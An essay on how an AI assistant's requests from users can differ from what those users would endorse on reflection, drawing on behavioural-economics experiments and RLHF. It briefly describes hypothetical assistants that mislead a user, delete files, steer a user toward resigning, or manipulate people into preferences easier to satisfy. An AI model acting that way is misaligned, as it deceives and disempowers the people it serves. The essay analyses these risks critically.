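# When a user's request is a weak sign of what they would endorse on reflection

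## What a request says and what it leaves out

An AI assistant learns what a person wants mainly from what the person asks for. That is usually enough, but people sometimes ask for things they would not stand by after thinking them over, and occasionally they ask because the assistant suggested it. Psychologists, economists and philosophers studied the difference between what people ask for and what they would approve of on reflection long before chatbots existed. The difference now matters in practice to companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, because their assistants act on requests by sending messages and changing files, and are trained partly on ratings that people give on the spot.

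Suppose a user comes home after a bad day and complains to an assistant about work. The assistant, which has access to the user's email, replies with sympathy and offers to draft a resignation letter. The user answers, "Yes, write it and send it tonight."

### Five senses of what the user wants

The *request* is that answer, in those words and at that moment. Its meaning depends heavily on the previous message, because "it" refers to a letter that only the assistant has mentioned.

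A *stated preference* is anything a person says they want, whether in an instruction, a survey or a rating. The request is one. If the same user said in a staff survey in March that they meant to stay another two years, that is a different stated preference, and the wording alone isn't enough to tell which of the two deserves more weight.

Choices are another kind of evidence. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, trace a tradition in economics of inferring what people prefer directly from what they choose. A preference inferred this way is called a *revealed preference*. The user has gone to work every morning for three years, which suggests a preference for keeping the job, or possibly just a dislike of job-hunting. Statements and choices also differ in much smaller matters. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had people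 describe their risk preferences in written instructions and also choose between pairs of lotteries. An AI agent working from the choices predicted people's decisions better, on average, than one working from the instructions. Users can also be wrong about their own reasons. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people named urgency as the main thing that made them want help with an email, but urgency did not predict which emails they picked.

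A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms when asked for it, so it depends on how the question is asked. Perhaps the user had never seriously considered resigning until the assistant made the offer. The user might have agreed just as quickly if the assistant had offered to draft a complaint to the personnel department.

*Reflective endorsement* is a person's approval of a preference after considering it with the relevant information and without pressure. The user endorses the resignation in this sense if they still think it right when they are rested and aware of their savings and notice period. They may well do so, as the concept does not favour caution. A user who wakes up relieved about the letter has endorsed it.

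*Constructive Alignment* (2026) formalizes a version of this. Let τ be the actual course of events and θ the person's preferences at the end of it. D(τ; θ) measures the person's dissatisfaction on looking back, and a tolerance ε sets how much of it is acceptable. D is high when the person would judge some readily available revision of τ to be better, such as sending the letter a week later or asking for a transfer first. A user who has a miserable spring without a salary therefore does not count as dissatisfied if they can see no better course that was open to them. The measure does not account for the fact that a person looking back may still lack information or be under pressure, and philosophers disagree about which standpoint should take priority.

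### Why the request and the endorsed preference can differ

The simplest reason is ambiguous wording. "Send it" could mean to the manager, to the personnel department or to the user's own inbox for a last look. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of how its models should behave, gives the milder example of a user who asks for "a word that means happy" and would probably like several to pick from. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the equivalent document for ChatGPT, gives a more serious one, in which a user asks an assistant to clean up the desktop and it deletes all the files. In each case the user knew what they wanted but the request didn't convey it clearly, so a more sensible reading or one short question would solve the problem.

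A clearly worded request can still rest on a false belief. The user may think that their contract lets them leave without notice and keep this year's bonus, when it does neither. Sometimes the assistant causes the error. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) imagine a person deciding whether to support a building project after an assistant has led them to believe that the site is degraded scrubland, when it is a forest with endangered species. The remedy is information, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe proposals for systems that would aim at what a person would want if better informed. These proposals work as long as the person has an underlying preference that the information can reveal.

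Suppose the user already knows about the notice period and the bonus, but tonight cares more about leaving the job than about either. In three weeks, when rent is due, those priorities will reverse. Repeating the facts will not resolve this conflict between what the user wants now and what they will want later. Nor can the assistant simply side with the later preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that preferences change through learning, but also through drift, deliberate choice and adapting to bad circumstances, and that in some of these cases the new preference is no better informed than the old one. *Constructive Alignment* notes that people can regret getting what they wanted at the time, and can later affirm something that felt like a sacrifice. A user whom the assistant talks out of resigning may regret staying the extra year.

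The user may also have had no settled preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) places people's answers on a spectrum. At one end are "non-attitudes", answers that people give to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, without holding any view. In the middle are constructed preferences, which carry partial information, mostly about which considerations were on the person's mind. At the other end are genuine preferences, which tend to stay the same over time and across different wordings, predict what the person does and fit with their related attitudes. If the user would have agreed as readily to a letter of complaint, their "yes" is decent evidence that they want something at work to change but poor evidence that they want to resign. A clarifying question such as "Do you really want to resign?" is less useful than it seems, because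 the user has no preference to report yet and will probably build one to fit the question.

Finally, the assistant may have shaped what the user wants. An *assistant-shaped request* is one whose content the assistant proposed or prompted earlier, and an *induced preference shift* is a change in what a person wants caused by an AI system's behaviour. This differs from having no settled preference, because the user may now firmly want to resign and keep wanting it for days, but it is doubtful how they came to want it. That origin is easy to overlook under OpenAI's rules for ranking instructions, which give instructions in a user's message authority over the assistant and give the assistant's own messages none. Once the user types "yes", the assistant's proposal becomes a user's instruction, with the same authority as a plan the user worked out alone. People often take up others' suggestions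 and are glad they did, so the origin of a request is only a reason to look at it again.

An assistant can resolve ambiguity by reading the request more carefully, and it can correct a false belief. Neither helps when the user's present and later wants conflict, when a preference is unsettled, or when the assistant itself has influenced what the user wants. These cases are the core of the problem, but they are easy to allege and hard to check. An assistant could suspect one of them behind almost any request it disliked, and a user who had spent a year planning to leave would rightly resent that suspicion. Askell and colleagues warn against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and Sharma and colleagues warn more sharply that even a well-intentioned AI risks disempowering the user if it substitutes its own value judgments for theirs.

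### Where requests and ratings serve as evidence

An assistant has to decide how to respond using the words of the request, the conversation so far and perhaps some history as evidence. The less the user has spelled out, the more the assistant must fill in. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* singles out assistants that act on their own, which have to supply missing details while controlling real-world side effects. In the resignation letter example, the missing details include the recipient, the last working day and, if the letter is to give one, the reason for leaving.

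Developers rely on the same kind of evidence much earlier, when they train the assistant. After its first stage of training, a language model only continues text. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a large model given the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. The classic method for turning such a model into an assistant has three steps. Developers first train it on examples of questions with good answers, so that it learns to answer questions. They then collect many human judgments about which of several replies is better and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those judgments. Finally, the assistant writes many replies, the reward model scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts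 the assistant so that high-scoring replies become more likely. This procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

The reward model's output is a single number for each reply. In the usual set-up, if replies A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

If two replies have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is one half, and a one-point lead raises it to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices people made. Suppose a rater compares two replies to the complaint about work, one that offers a resignation letter and one that asks what happened that day. The rater picks the offer because it seems more helpful. The reward model receives only that choice, which doesn't show whether the rater holds a firm view about how to treat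 unhappy employees or made one up on the spot. The rater also chooses before anyone has resigned, so the choice can't reflect how resigning turned out.

Ghafouri and colleagues say developers who use such data assume that each rater has a preference about the replies, that the task captures it, and that combining many raters' answers recovers the true signal where they disagree. They think raters probably have stable preferences and report them correctly when one reply is plainly better than the other, but that the assumptions are less reliable for questions that involve values or that the rater has never considered. Raters' connection to their own choices is also weaker than it seems, since in experiments reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), people failed to notice when the researchers had swapped the preference they gave.

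RLHF is now only one of the ways companies train assistants. Lambert describes a newer method, used alongside it, that rewards a model for answers a program can check, as in mathematics. Sharma and colleagues note that developers also generate training material from written specifications of how a model should behave. Human feedback is still central. No program can check whether someone ought to have resigned, so for that sort of advice developers must rely on people's judgments or on written principles.

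When developers misjudge what a set of ratings shows, they affect more people than an assistant does when it misjudges one request and leaves one person with a letter to take back. The developers' mistake is built into every conversation the assistant has afterwards, including its offers to tired people in the evening.

### When the difference matters

For most requests, there is little or no difference between what users ask for and what they would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula wants the formula, and will still want it tomorrow. Askell and colleagues describe the vast majority of Claude's work as everyday tasks such as coding, writing and analysis. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give buying groceries and planning a trip as examples of narrow settings where people generally know how to make trade-offs, such as price against quality or time against comfort. In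 these settings, a system can learn the trade-offs from people without much harm.

Sharma and colleagues provide the best evidence of where problems are concentrated. They used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could distort a user's beliefs or in which the user handed over moral judgments or value-laden actions to the assistant. Severe forms of each appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. With moderate forms included, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% in those about health or about society and culture, and below 1% in those about software development, which accounted for roughly 40% of all use. These figures measure only the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what a person's values are. They show where a request is more likely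 to mislead, but not how often it does.

The resignation letter has several features that make the difference between what a user requests and what they would endorse on reflection worth an assistant's attention. The stakes are high because a salary depends on the decision. The choice also depends on how much security the user will give up for peace of mind, which is a matter of personal values that no outsider can work out for them. Finally, few people resign often enough to get used to it, and people are most likely to construct a preference as they go when a choice is unfamiliar.

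The user's answer contains two requests, "write it" and "send it tonight", and only the second is hard to undo. An unwanted draft takes a few seconds to delete, so it hardly matters how sure the user was about wanting one. OpenAI lists sending an email, along with deleting a file, among the actions that can be difficult or impossible to reverse. Almost all of the risk therefore comes from sending the email, and how risky that is depends on facts the request leaves out. If the user had signed a contract with a new employer last week, sending a resignation email would be routine.

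## How people form preferences while being asked about them

Much of the evidence that people construct preferences on the spot comes from experiments with small bets. In the 1960s psychologists noticed that people choosing between bets relied mainly on the chances of winning, while people pricing a bet relied mainly on the sums of money. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, reasoned that a person might therefore choose one bet but put a higher price on the other.

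### One pair of bets

One of their pairs, with the sums in dollars, consists of a safe bet and a long shot. The safe bet has 35 chances in 36 of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1. The long shot has 11 chances in 36 of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. The expected value of a bet is what it would pay on average over many plays:

safe bet: (35/36 × $4) − (1/36 × $1) = $3.86

long shot: (11/36 × $16) − (25/36 × $1.50) = $3.85

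A cautious person might prefer the safe bet and a bolder person might prefer the long shot, and neither would be making a mistake. But people should put the higher price on whichever bet they prefer.

Fourteen students played this pair and five similar ones on a roulette wheel, for points that they exchanged for up to $8 in cash. Each student chose between the two bets in every pair three times. Before the last round, the one that counted, the experimenter reminded him of his earlier answers and invited him to change them. The student then named the lowest price at which he would sell each bet. The wheel produced a random offer, and he sold the bet if the offer matched or beat his price and played it if not. Since his price did not affect the offer, he did best by naming exactly what the bet was worth to him.

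Over the six pairs, the students chose the safe bet 48 times out of 84. In 27 of those 48 cases, they put a higher price on the long shot. The opposite reversal, in which a student chose the long shot but priced the safe bet higher, happened only 4 times in 36. In a larger experiment with imaginary bets, 127 of 173 students (73%) reversed every time they chose the safe bet. They also reported fairly strong preferences, averaging close to 3 on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), and the average was just as high for the choices they later contradicted.

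Lichtenstein and Slovic explain the pattern by *anchoring*, in which a person starts from a convenient number and adjusts it too little. Someone pricing the long shot starts from the $16 prize and lowers it to allow for the poor odds and the possible loss. Reaching the expected value takes a cut of more than $12, and most people stop well short. The safe bet's $4 prize is only 14 cents above its expected value, so there is little room for error. In the experiment with 173 students, selling prices averaged $3.56 above expected value for the long shots and 7 cents below it for the safe bets. People choosing between two bets have no such starting number and can compare odds with odds and prizes with prizes.

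A third experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supported this account. When the long shot carried the bigger possible loss, people chose the safe bet more often, but their prices hardly changed. When its prize was bigger, their prices rose but their choices stayed the same. One student, challenged about a price that ignored the odds, said that choosing and bidding had given him "two different perspectives on the problem".

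The experimenter also interviewed eleven students who had reversed and pressed them to resolve the contradiction. Six gave way quickly. Three did so only after he explained how their answers could cost them money. Suppose a student prefers the safe bet but values it at $4 and the long shot at $6. The experimenter sells him the long shot for $6, swaps it for the safe bet, which the student likes better, and buys that back for $4. The student is now $2 poorer, owns no bet, and should be willing to start again. The last two understood this and still insisted that their answers reflected how they felt about the bets.

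### Procedure invariance

People often rank two bets differently when they choose between them than when they price each one separately. Economists had assumed *procedure invariance*, the principle that equivalent ways of asking for a preference should give the same ranking. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, compares the principle to weighing. One can find the heavier of two objects by putting them on opposite sides of a balance or by weighing each on a scale, and the answer is the same. Choosing between bets is like using the balance, and pricing them one at a time is like using the scale.

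A reversal could also occur because the person's preferences are circular. The student who values the bets at $4 and $6 may prefer the long shot to $5, $5 to the safe bet, and the safe bet to the long shot. In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested this by having people choose between each bet and a sum between their two prices, such as $5 in this case. Someone with circular preferences would choose the long shot over the $5, while someone who had overpriced the long shot would take the $5 despite having just asked for $6. Slovic reports that 10% of the reversals were circular and the other 90% violated procedure invariance. Overpricing of the long shot alone accounted for nearly two-thirds of all reversals.

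The problem also arises outside gambling. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic described two road safety programmes to people in Israel, where about 600 people a year were dying in traffic accidents. One programme would cut deaths to 500 for $55 million, and the other would cut them to 570 for $12 million. When asked to choose, 67% of people picked the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same programmes with one cost missing and filled in the figure that would make the two equally attractive. Judging by those figures, only 4% favoured the programme that saved more lives. Slovic's explanation is that choosing leads people to look for a good reason, and saving lives is a very good one, whereas filling in a number makes them weigh lives against money. A government that wanted to know which programme its citizens preferred could therefore get either answer, depending on how it asked.

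### Economists try to remove the effect

If preferences depend on the method of asking, much of economic theory is in doubt. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott therefore ran experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics", as they wrote in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). According to Slovic, they worked from a list of thirteen objections. One was that participants might have behaved oddly because psychologists ran the earlier experiments, so economists ran the new ones.

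A more serious objection was that people had too little reason to think hard. Grether and Plott paid one group a flat $7 and let another play for real money. They also suspected that the word "sell" might prompt people to haggle, so in a separate experiment they asked for the sum that a person would find as attractive as the bet. Reversals persisted in all these conditions. When people chose the safe bet, their prices conflicted with that choice 56% of the time in the flat-fee group and 70% of the time in the group playing for money.

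Grether and Plott concluded that real money made preference reversal stronger, but Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, shows that this depends on how one counts. People playing for money chose the safe bet less often, which left fewer occasions for the usual reversal, and such reversals fell slightly as a share of all decisions, from 29% to 26%. Braga also discusses a later objection by the economist Glenn Harrison, who calculated that an inconsistent answer in such experiments cost a participant less than a cent on average. Braga replies that the true cost may be several times higher, because nobody can observe what a bet is worth to a person. Still, even a few cents may not make a student reconsider.

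Experimenters eventually had more success reducing preference reversals with markets. Slovic credits Chu and Chu, and Cox and Grether, with eliminating reversals by combining repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Collins and James (2015) say only that Cox and Grether reduced them. Few people make decisions under such conditions, and it is debatable whether participants who stopped reversing their preferences had found out what they wanted or had only learned not to contradict themselves.

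### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

Consistency is weak evidence of a real preference. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reports an experiment in which 55 business students looked at six products, such as wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each product, the students said whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then named the most they would pay. They had a real chance of having to buy something at that price. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet over 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, so they knew which item they wanted more even though they had little idea what either was worth to them.

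Unfamiliarity with the goods might explain this, so Ariely and his co-authors tested an experience that people could sample in full beforehand. They played an unpleasant high-pitched noise to 132 people for 30 seconds, then asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. They mentioned no sum to the rest. Over nine later trials, everyone named the lowest payment they would accept for noises of various lengths. The 50-cent group asked for 60 cents on average, and the 10-cent group asked for 40. Both groups asked for sensibly proportioned increases for longer noises, and the gap between them did not close with practice.

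Ariely and colleagues call this combination *coherent arbitrariness*. In their account, a person starts with a range of acceptable prices. Hearing a number within that range can influence the person's first answer, which then serves as a precedent for later ones. An observer who sees only the later answers will find orderly preferences and may not suspect that the starting point was arbitrary. In another experiment, participants heard three different noises, with a different suggested payment for each. The suggestion for the first noise influenced their price for the third more than the suggestion made just before they gave that price.

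Other researchers have had trouble reproducing effects of this size. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found only very weak anchoring when they tested prices for consumer goods and lotteries in 2012. Two years later, Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the noise experiment and found a much smaller effect than the original. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides reviewed the research on anchoring and prices in 2021 and found a moderate average effect. A random number can probably shift what people say they would pay, but the threefold difference for the keyboard is a poor estimate of the size of the effect.

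### Choice blindness

Anchoring affects how people arrive at an answer. Other experiments tested how well people know an answer they have already given. Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive (*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, 2005). After some choices, the experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the fifteen trials, he used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected.

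People immediately noticed only 46 of 354 swaps, or 13%. Even including swaps that people mentioned only in an interview afterwards, the researchers counted no more than 26% as noticed. Whether the two faces looked alike made no difference. People noticed more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but even then, with dissimilar faces, they immediately noticed no more than 27% of the swaps.

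Some participants justified their choice by a feature that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Independent raters found the explanations for the swapped photographs as confident, detailed and emotional as the ones people gave for their actual choices. A few participants described the original face, for example by praising the smile of a woman who wasn't smiling in the photograph they were holding, so some trace of the first choice had survived. Johansson and colleagues call the failure to notice the swap *choice blindness*.

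People can also fail to notice changes to their stated moral views, which they probably know better than their preferences among faces in a laboratory. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave people a paper survey on moral principles and current controversies, then secretly reversed some of their answers. Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one of two. Many then argued coherently for the opposite of the view they had stated moments earlier. The raters in *Aligning to Illusions* who missed swapped preferences made the same kind of error.

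Someone who fails to notice a swap may still have had a preference. They may have forgotten which photograph they chose, or trusted the experimenter not to cheat. But the experiments cast doubt on people's explanations as evidence of their preferences, since people gave good reasons for choices they had never made.

A choice falsely attributed to someone can also influence their later choices. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that in earlier experiments people's preference for the swapped-in option increased within seconds. In one of these, Johansson, Hall and others had people choose between the same faces again. People more often picked a face they had first rejected if the experimenter had passed it off as their choice. Strandberg and colleagues reported in 2018 that political attitudes could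 shift in the same way and that the change was still measurable a week later. The change was larger among people who had argued for the false answer than among those who had only confirmed it.

### Non-attitudes

Participants in these experiments had something in front of them to judge, but survey respondents often face questions about matters they have never thought about. In a 1964 essay, the political scientist Philip Converse analysed interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 65% took the same side from one interview to the next, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered by tossing a coin.

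On a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business, Converse found that answers four years apart differed no more than answers two years apart. If people had simply been changing their minds, the longer gap should have produced bigger differences. He concluded that a minority held firm opinions and the rest were answering more or less at random. He called these answers *non-attitudes*, the term Ghafouri and colleagues use for one end of their spectrum.

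Converse's critics partly blamed the questions. In 1975 Christopher Achen estimated how much of the instability came from vague survey items and concluded that the underlying opinions were much more stable than the answers. A respondent who says yes one year and no two years later may have read the question differently each time. Researchers can repeat a question to test whether the answer is stable, including when they ask people to rate AI replies, but an unstable answer may result from a bad question or from the lack of a real opinion.

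### Whether stable preferences lie underneath

Plott's experiments with Grether had failed to remove preference reversals. In 1996 he proposed the *discovered preference hypothesis* to reconcile these reversals with economics. According to the hypothesis, people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and incentives to find out what they are. Their choices are impulsive and partly random when a decision is unfamiliar, and become more systematic with experience.

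Some of the evidence on bets fits this hypothesis. In an experiment by Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel, people made a full set of choices and valuations, played one of them for real and then did everything again. Braga counted the usual reversals as a share of all decisions and found that they fell from 32.5% to 18.2%. The experimenters counted only the cases in which people had chosen the safe bet, and they found no significant change.

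Ariely and colleagues tested more directly whether people discover their true values, in which case they should reach the same values whatever their starting point. They had people in small groups bid against one another for payment to listen to the noise, after suggesting 10 cents to some groups and $1 to others. Over nine rounds, the bids within each group drew closer together, but the groups that started from 10 cents stayed far apart from those that started from $1. The later failures to reproduce strong anchoring weaken this objection to Plott but do not remove it.

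In 2008, the marketing scholar Itamar Simonson offered a different defense of stable preferences. He argued that people also have inherent preferences, which may lie dormant until they encounter something that satisfies them. Someone can like a new kind of product immediately, and the wording of an advertisement doesn't fully explain why they still like it years later. Experiments on constructed preferences are poorly suited to detecting such tastes because researchers usually pair options of nearly equal value, where a small influence can change the decision. When Harrison made the safe bet worth a dollar more than the long shot, reversals of both kinds fell from 45% of choices to 10%. A dollar was a large difference for bets of this size, so most people had little doubt about which bet they preferred.

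People may also have preferences that are real but imprecise. In a 1951 study, Mosteller and Nogee repeatedly offered people a gamble with one chance in three of losing 5 cents and two in three of winning a prize, and they varied the size of the prize. One man always refused when the prize was 7 cents or less and always accepted at 16 cents, but in between he accepted only some of the time, and more often as the prize grew. If asked just once about a prize in that range, he would have given a definite answer, but he might have given the opposite one a week later.

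Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, tested whether this kind of variation could explain reversals. Their 184 participants considered a safe bet, with an 80% chance of £12, and a long shot, with a 25% chance of £50. They chose between each bet and various sums of cash, four times for each sum. From these choices, Loomes and Pogrebna worked out the sum at which each person would take the bet about half the time, and treated that sum as the bet's value to that person. The same people also valued each bet directly, by moving a slider to the amount of cash they thought was worth as much as the bet.

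Only 12 people showed the usual reversal when their values were worked out from repeated choices, but 117 did when the values came from the slider. The long shot was worth an average of £6.55 by the first method and £18.32 by the second. Eighty-five people set the slider for the long shot above £12, the most the safe bet could pay, yet chose the safe bet all eight times they had the option. Loomes and Pogrebna found people fairly consistent within each task, since those who set the slider high for one long shot usually set it high for another. But a person's slider value for a long shot poorly predicted the value implied by their choices. Once repeated choices are taken into account, most people no longer appear to have circular preferences, but procedure invariance still fails. Loomes and Pogrebna decline to say which method reveals what people truly want.

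### When a preference is likely to be stable

Together, these experiments give reason to trust a preference when the person has faced the same decision several times, has lived with the results and sees a clear difference between the options. Someone who has bought the same coffee for years meets all these conditions. Slovic expects people to construct their preferences when a decision is important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. His examples include choices of jobs, homes and surgical treatments, and the results of such choices can take years to appear.

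Everyday requests to an AI assistant, such as one for a spreadsheet formula, are more like the coffee example. Many users also arrive with a request already in mind, whereas the students in the laboratory had not thought about roulette bets until a psychologist asked about them. A request that a user thought of unprompted is probably better evidence of what they would endorse on reflection than a "yes" to something the assistant proposed.

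Parts of the same request can deserve different amounts of trust. Suppose a user wants an email asking for a pay rise, the assistant suggests 10%, and the user agrees. The wish for more money is probably firm, but the figure may come largely from the assistant's suggestion, and the user might have accepted 7% or 15% just as easily. If the user then asks for 5% more holiday pay and a bonus in proportion, the consistency of these figures is little evidence that the user would endorse them on reflection, since they may all follow from the first one.

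A user's reasons need similar care. If the assistant asks why 10% is right, the user will probably be able to explain, but people in the choice blindness experiments could also explain choices they had never made. The explanation is stronger evidence if it includes something the assistant could not have supplied, such as a colleague's salary or an offer from another firm. With the user who agreed to send a resignation letter after a bad day, the assistant would learn more from one complaint made a month earlier, before anybody had mentioned resigning, than from three more messages that evening about how unbearable the job is.

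## What choices and statements each reveal

If people's answers depend on how someone asks, one remedy is to watch what they choose instead. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed this in 1938 because he wanted to define preference by choice, without reference to what goes on in anyone's mind. A buyer who picks tea over coffee at the same price reveals a preference for tea. If the same buyer picks coffee the next day at the same prices, no single ranking fits both choices. As long as the choices don't conflict like this, an economist can construct a ranking that fits them all and use it to predict the next choice.

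Older theories of choice started from a preference, such as a liking for tea, and derived the purchase from it. Revealed preference theory starts from the purchase and treats the preference as a formal description of it, as *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Samuelson's proposal to do without mental states was highly influential, but most economists never gave them up. They did continue to infer preferences from behaviour. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) notes that economists who judge whether a policy benefits people almost always assume that people's choices represent their true interests.

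Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, criticised this way of thinking for two decades, from *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) to *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). In *Rational Fools* (1977), he objects that economists give a person a single ranking and expect it to describe their choices, their welfare, their interests and their idea of what ought to be done, though these can all differ. For example, an attendance record doesn't show why the user has gone to work every morning for three years. They may like the job, wrongly believe that no one else would hire them, or go out of habit. They may also have promised a colleague to see a project through, although leaving would make them happier. Sen calls this last kind of motive *commitment*.

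Sen also argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without knowing something about the reasons for them. A standard example is a guest who takes a biscuit when there are two on the plate but not when there is only one. The guest seems to prefer a biscuit to nothing in the first case and nothing to a biscuit in the second, but the choices are consistent if the guest thinks it is rude to take the last biscuit.

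### When choices mislead

Beshears and colleagues list five conditions under which people's choices are a poor guide to their interests: passive choice, complexity, lack of experience, marketing, and trade-offs between the present and the future. Much of their evidence comes from American workplace retirement plans.

When people choose passively, the result can depend heavily on the default. At four companies where new employees had to sign up for the retirement plan, between 25% and 43% had joined after six months. When the companies enrolled people automatically and let them opt out, the figure was between 86% and 96%. Views on retirement are unlikely to have differed that much. Many people put off the paperwork or took the default as advice. Under a third arrangement, employees had to decide one way or the other, and enrolment was between the two, slightly closer to the automatic plans.

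Complexity also discourages people from joining investment plans. For every ten extra funds on a plan's menu, participation was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower. Inexperience is expensive too. New credit card holders paid four times as much in fees as people who had held a card for at least four years. If they had been happy to pay $30 for the convenience of settling a bill late, they would have gone on paying it. Marketing may partly explain why investors buy expensive index funds when others track the same shares for about a tenth of the fee.

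The problem with timing needs some arithmetic. Suppose a chore costs 4 units of effort and brings 6 units of benefit one period later, and a person gives everything in the future half the weight of the present. From a week away, both the effort and the benefit lie in the future:

(−½ × 4) + (½ × 6) = +1

On the day, the effort counts in full:

−4 + (½ × 6) = −1

The person will plan the chore every week and put it off every time. Both the plan and the delay are choices, so choices alone don't show which deserves more weight.

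Several of these conditions can apply at once when a user accepts an assistant's suggestion. The assistant has supplied a default, the matter may be complicated and new to the user, and the drawbacks may appear only months later.

### When statements mislead

Economists have usually distrusted what people say about their preferences because people can state a preference without bearing its consequences. A user who tells an assistant to be merciless about their novel doesn't face those consequences until the criticism arrives. People may also describe the person they would like to be, or say what will make a good impression. At one company that Beshears and colleagues discuss, two-thirds of employees surveyed said they were saving too little. A third of that group said they would raise their contributions within two months, but almost none did.

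The employees may have meant what they said but failed to act out of inertia, as the enrolment figures suggest. Smokers are a clearer case. In American data from 2000, 70% of smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had stopped for at least a day in the previous year and then started again. Smokers who make that effort do want to quit. Beshears and colleagues add that people act, as well as speak, to impress others, so a wish to look good is hardly a reason to trust behaviour and ignore speech.

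Statements have some advantages over choices. A researcher can ask a diner in the afternoon how many courses she plans to eat, but can observe her choice only at the table, when the dessert tray is in front of her. People can also say how sure they are. In an experiment with index funds, people who chose cheap funds were more confident in their decision than those who chose expensive ones, so low confidence may help identify mistaken choices.

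### Opposite goals, opposite errors

It is tempting to think that enough observation would sort the errors from the preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that it would not. They describe a person by a goal R, which gives every possible act a score, and a *planner* p, which turns the goal into behaviour and contains all the person's good sense, biases and mistakes. The result is a *policy* π, a complete account of what the person would do in every situation:

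π = p(R)

An observer sees only a person's behaviour, π, and has to infer both their goal, R, and the planner, p, that turns the goal into behaviour. For any behaviour and any goal, some planner connects them.

Suppose a user sends a resignation letter. Let R score sending it at +1 and keeping the job at −1. Reversing the goal gives −R, which swaps the scores:

goal R, planner picks the highest score: send (+1), keep (−1) → the user sends the letter

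goal −R, planner picks the lowest score: send (−1), keep (+1) → the user sends the letter

A user who wants to leave and acts sensibly would send the letter, but so would a user who wants to stay and always picks the worst option. Observing the user in other situations doesn't help, because both explanations predict the same action every time.

The reversed account is absurd, but we can't reject it in the usual way, by pointing to a simpler theory that fits the facts. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given goal and planner. Reversing both adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so the reversed account is about as simple as the sensible one. Other absurd accounts are even simpler. One is that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. Another is that the person is perfectly rational and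 wants exactly what they do at each moment, which leaves no room for mistakes.

A believable account has to include much more, such as how strongly an arbitrary number affects what someone will pay and why the effect is greater for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim informally, since a precise definition of "believable" would solve the problem. If they are right, a system that looks for the simplest explanation will tend to choose a wrong one.

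People judge one another's wants and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which they can't have learned from observation alone. For example, Alice has a strong poker hand and stays in against Bob, who is betting with great confidence. She may want his money and expect to win because the odds favor her, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose because he seems so confident. An observer could watch how she plays when she already knows his cards, but would still have to assume that she then chooses the play that gets her what she wants.

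Asking Alice what she wants raises the same difficulty, since speaking is also behaviour. To believe her answer, we have to assume that people generally know what they want and say so. That assumption is sensible, but people in experiments have defended choices they never made, which is a reason not to rely on it too heavily.

The same problem arises when a system influences the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements and conclude from the sales that people really like the products. The sales could mean either that the buyers have a new preference or that the advertisements overrode the preference they had. A system that gives even a small probability to the first explanation may do better, by its own measure, if it replaces people's preferences with ones that are easier to satisfy.

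### The impulsive and the deliberate self

One way to supply the missing assumption is to decide in advance which part of a person to believe. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) do this for social media in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, which compares a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host might refill the bowl even though the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably have welcomed a refill.

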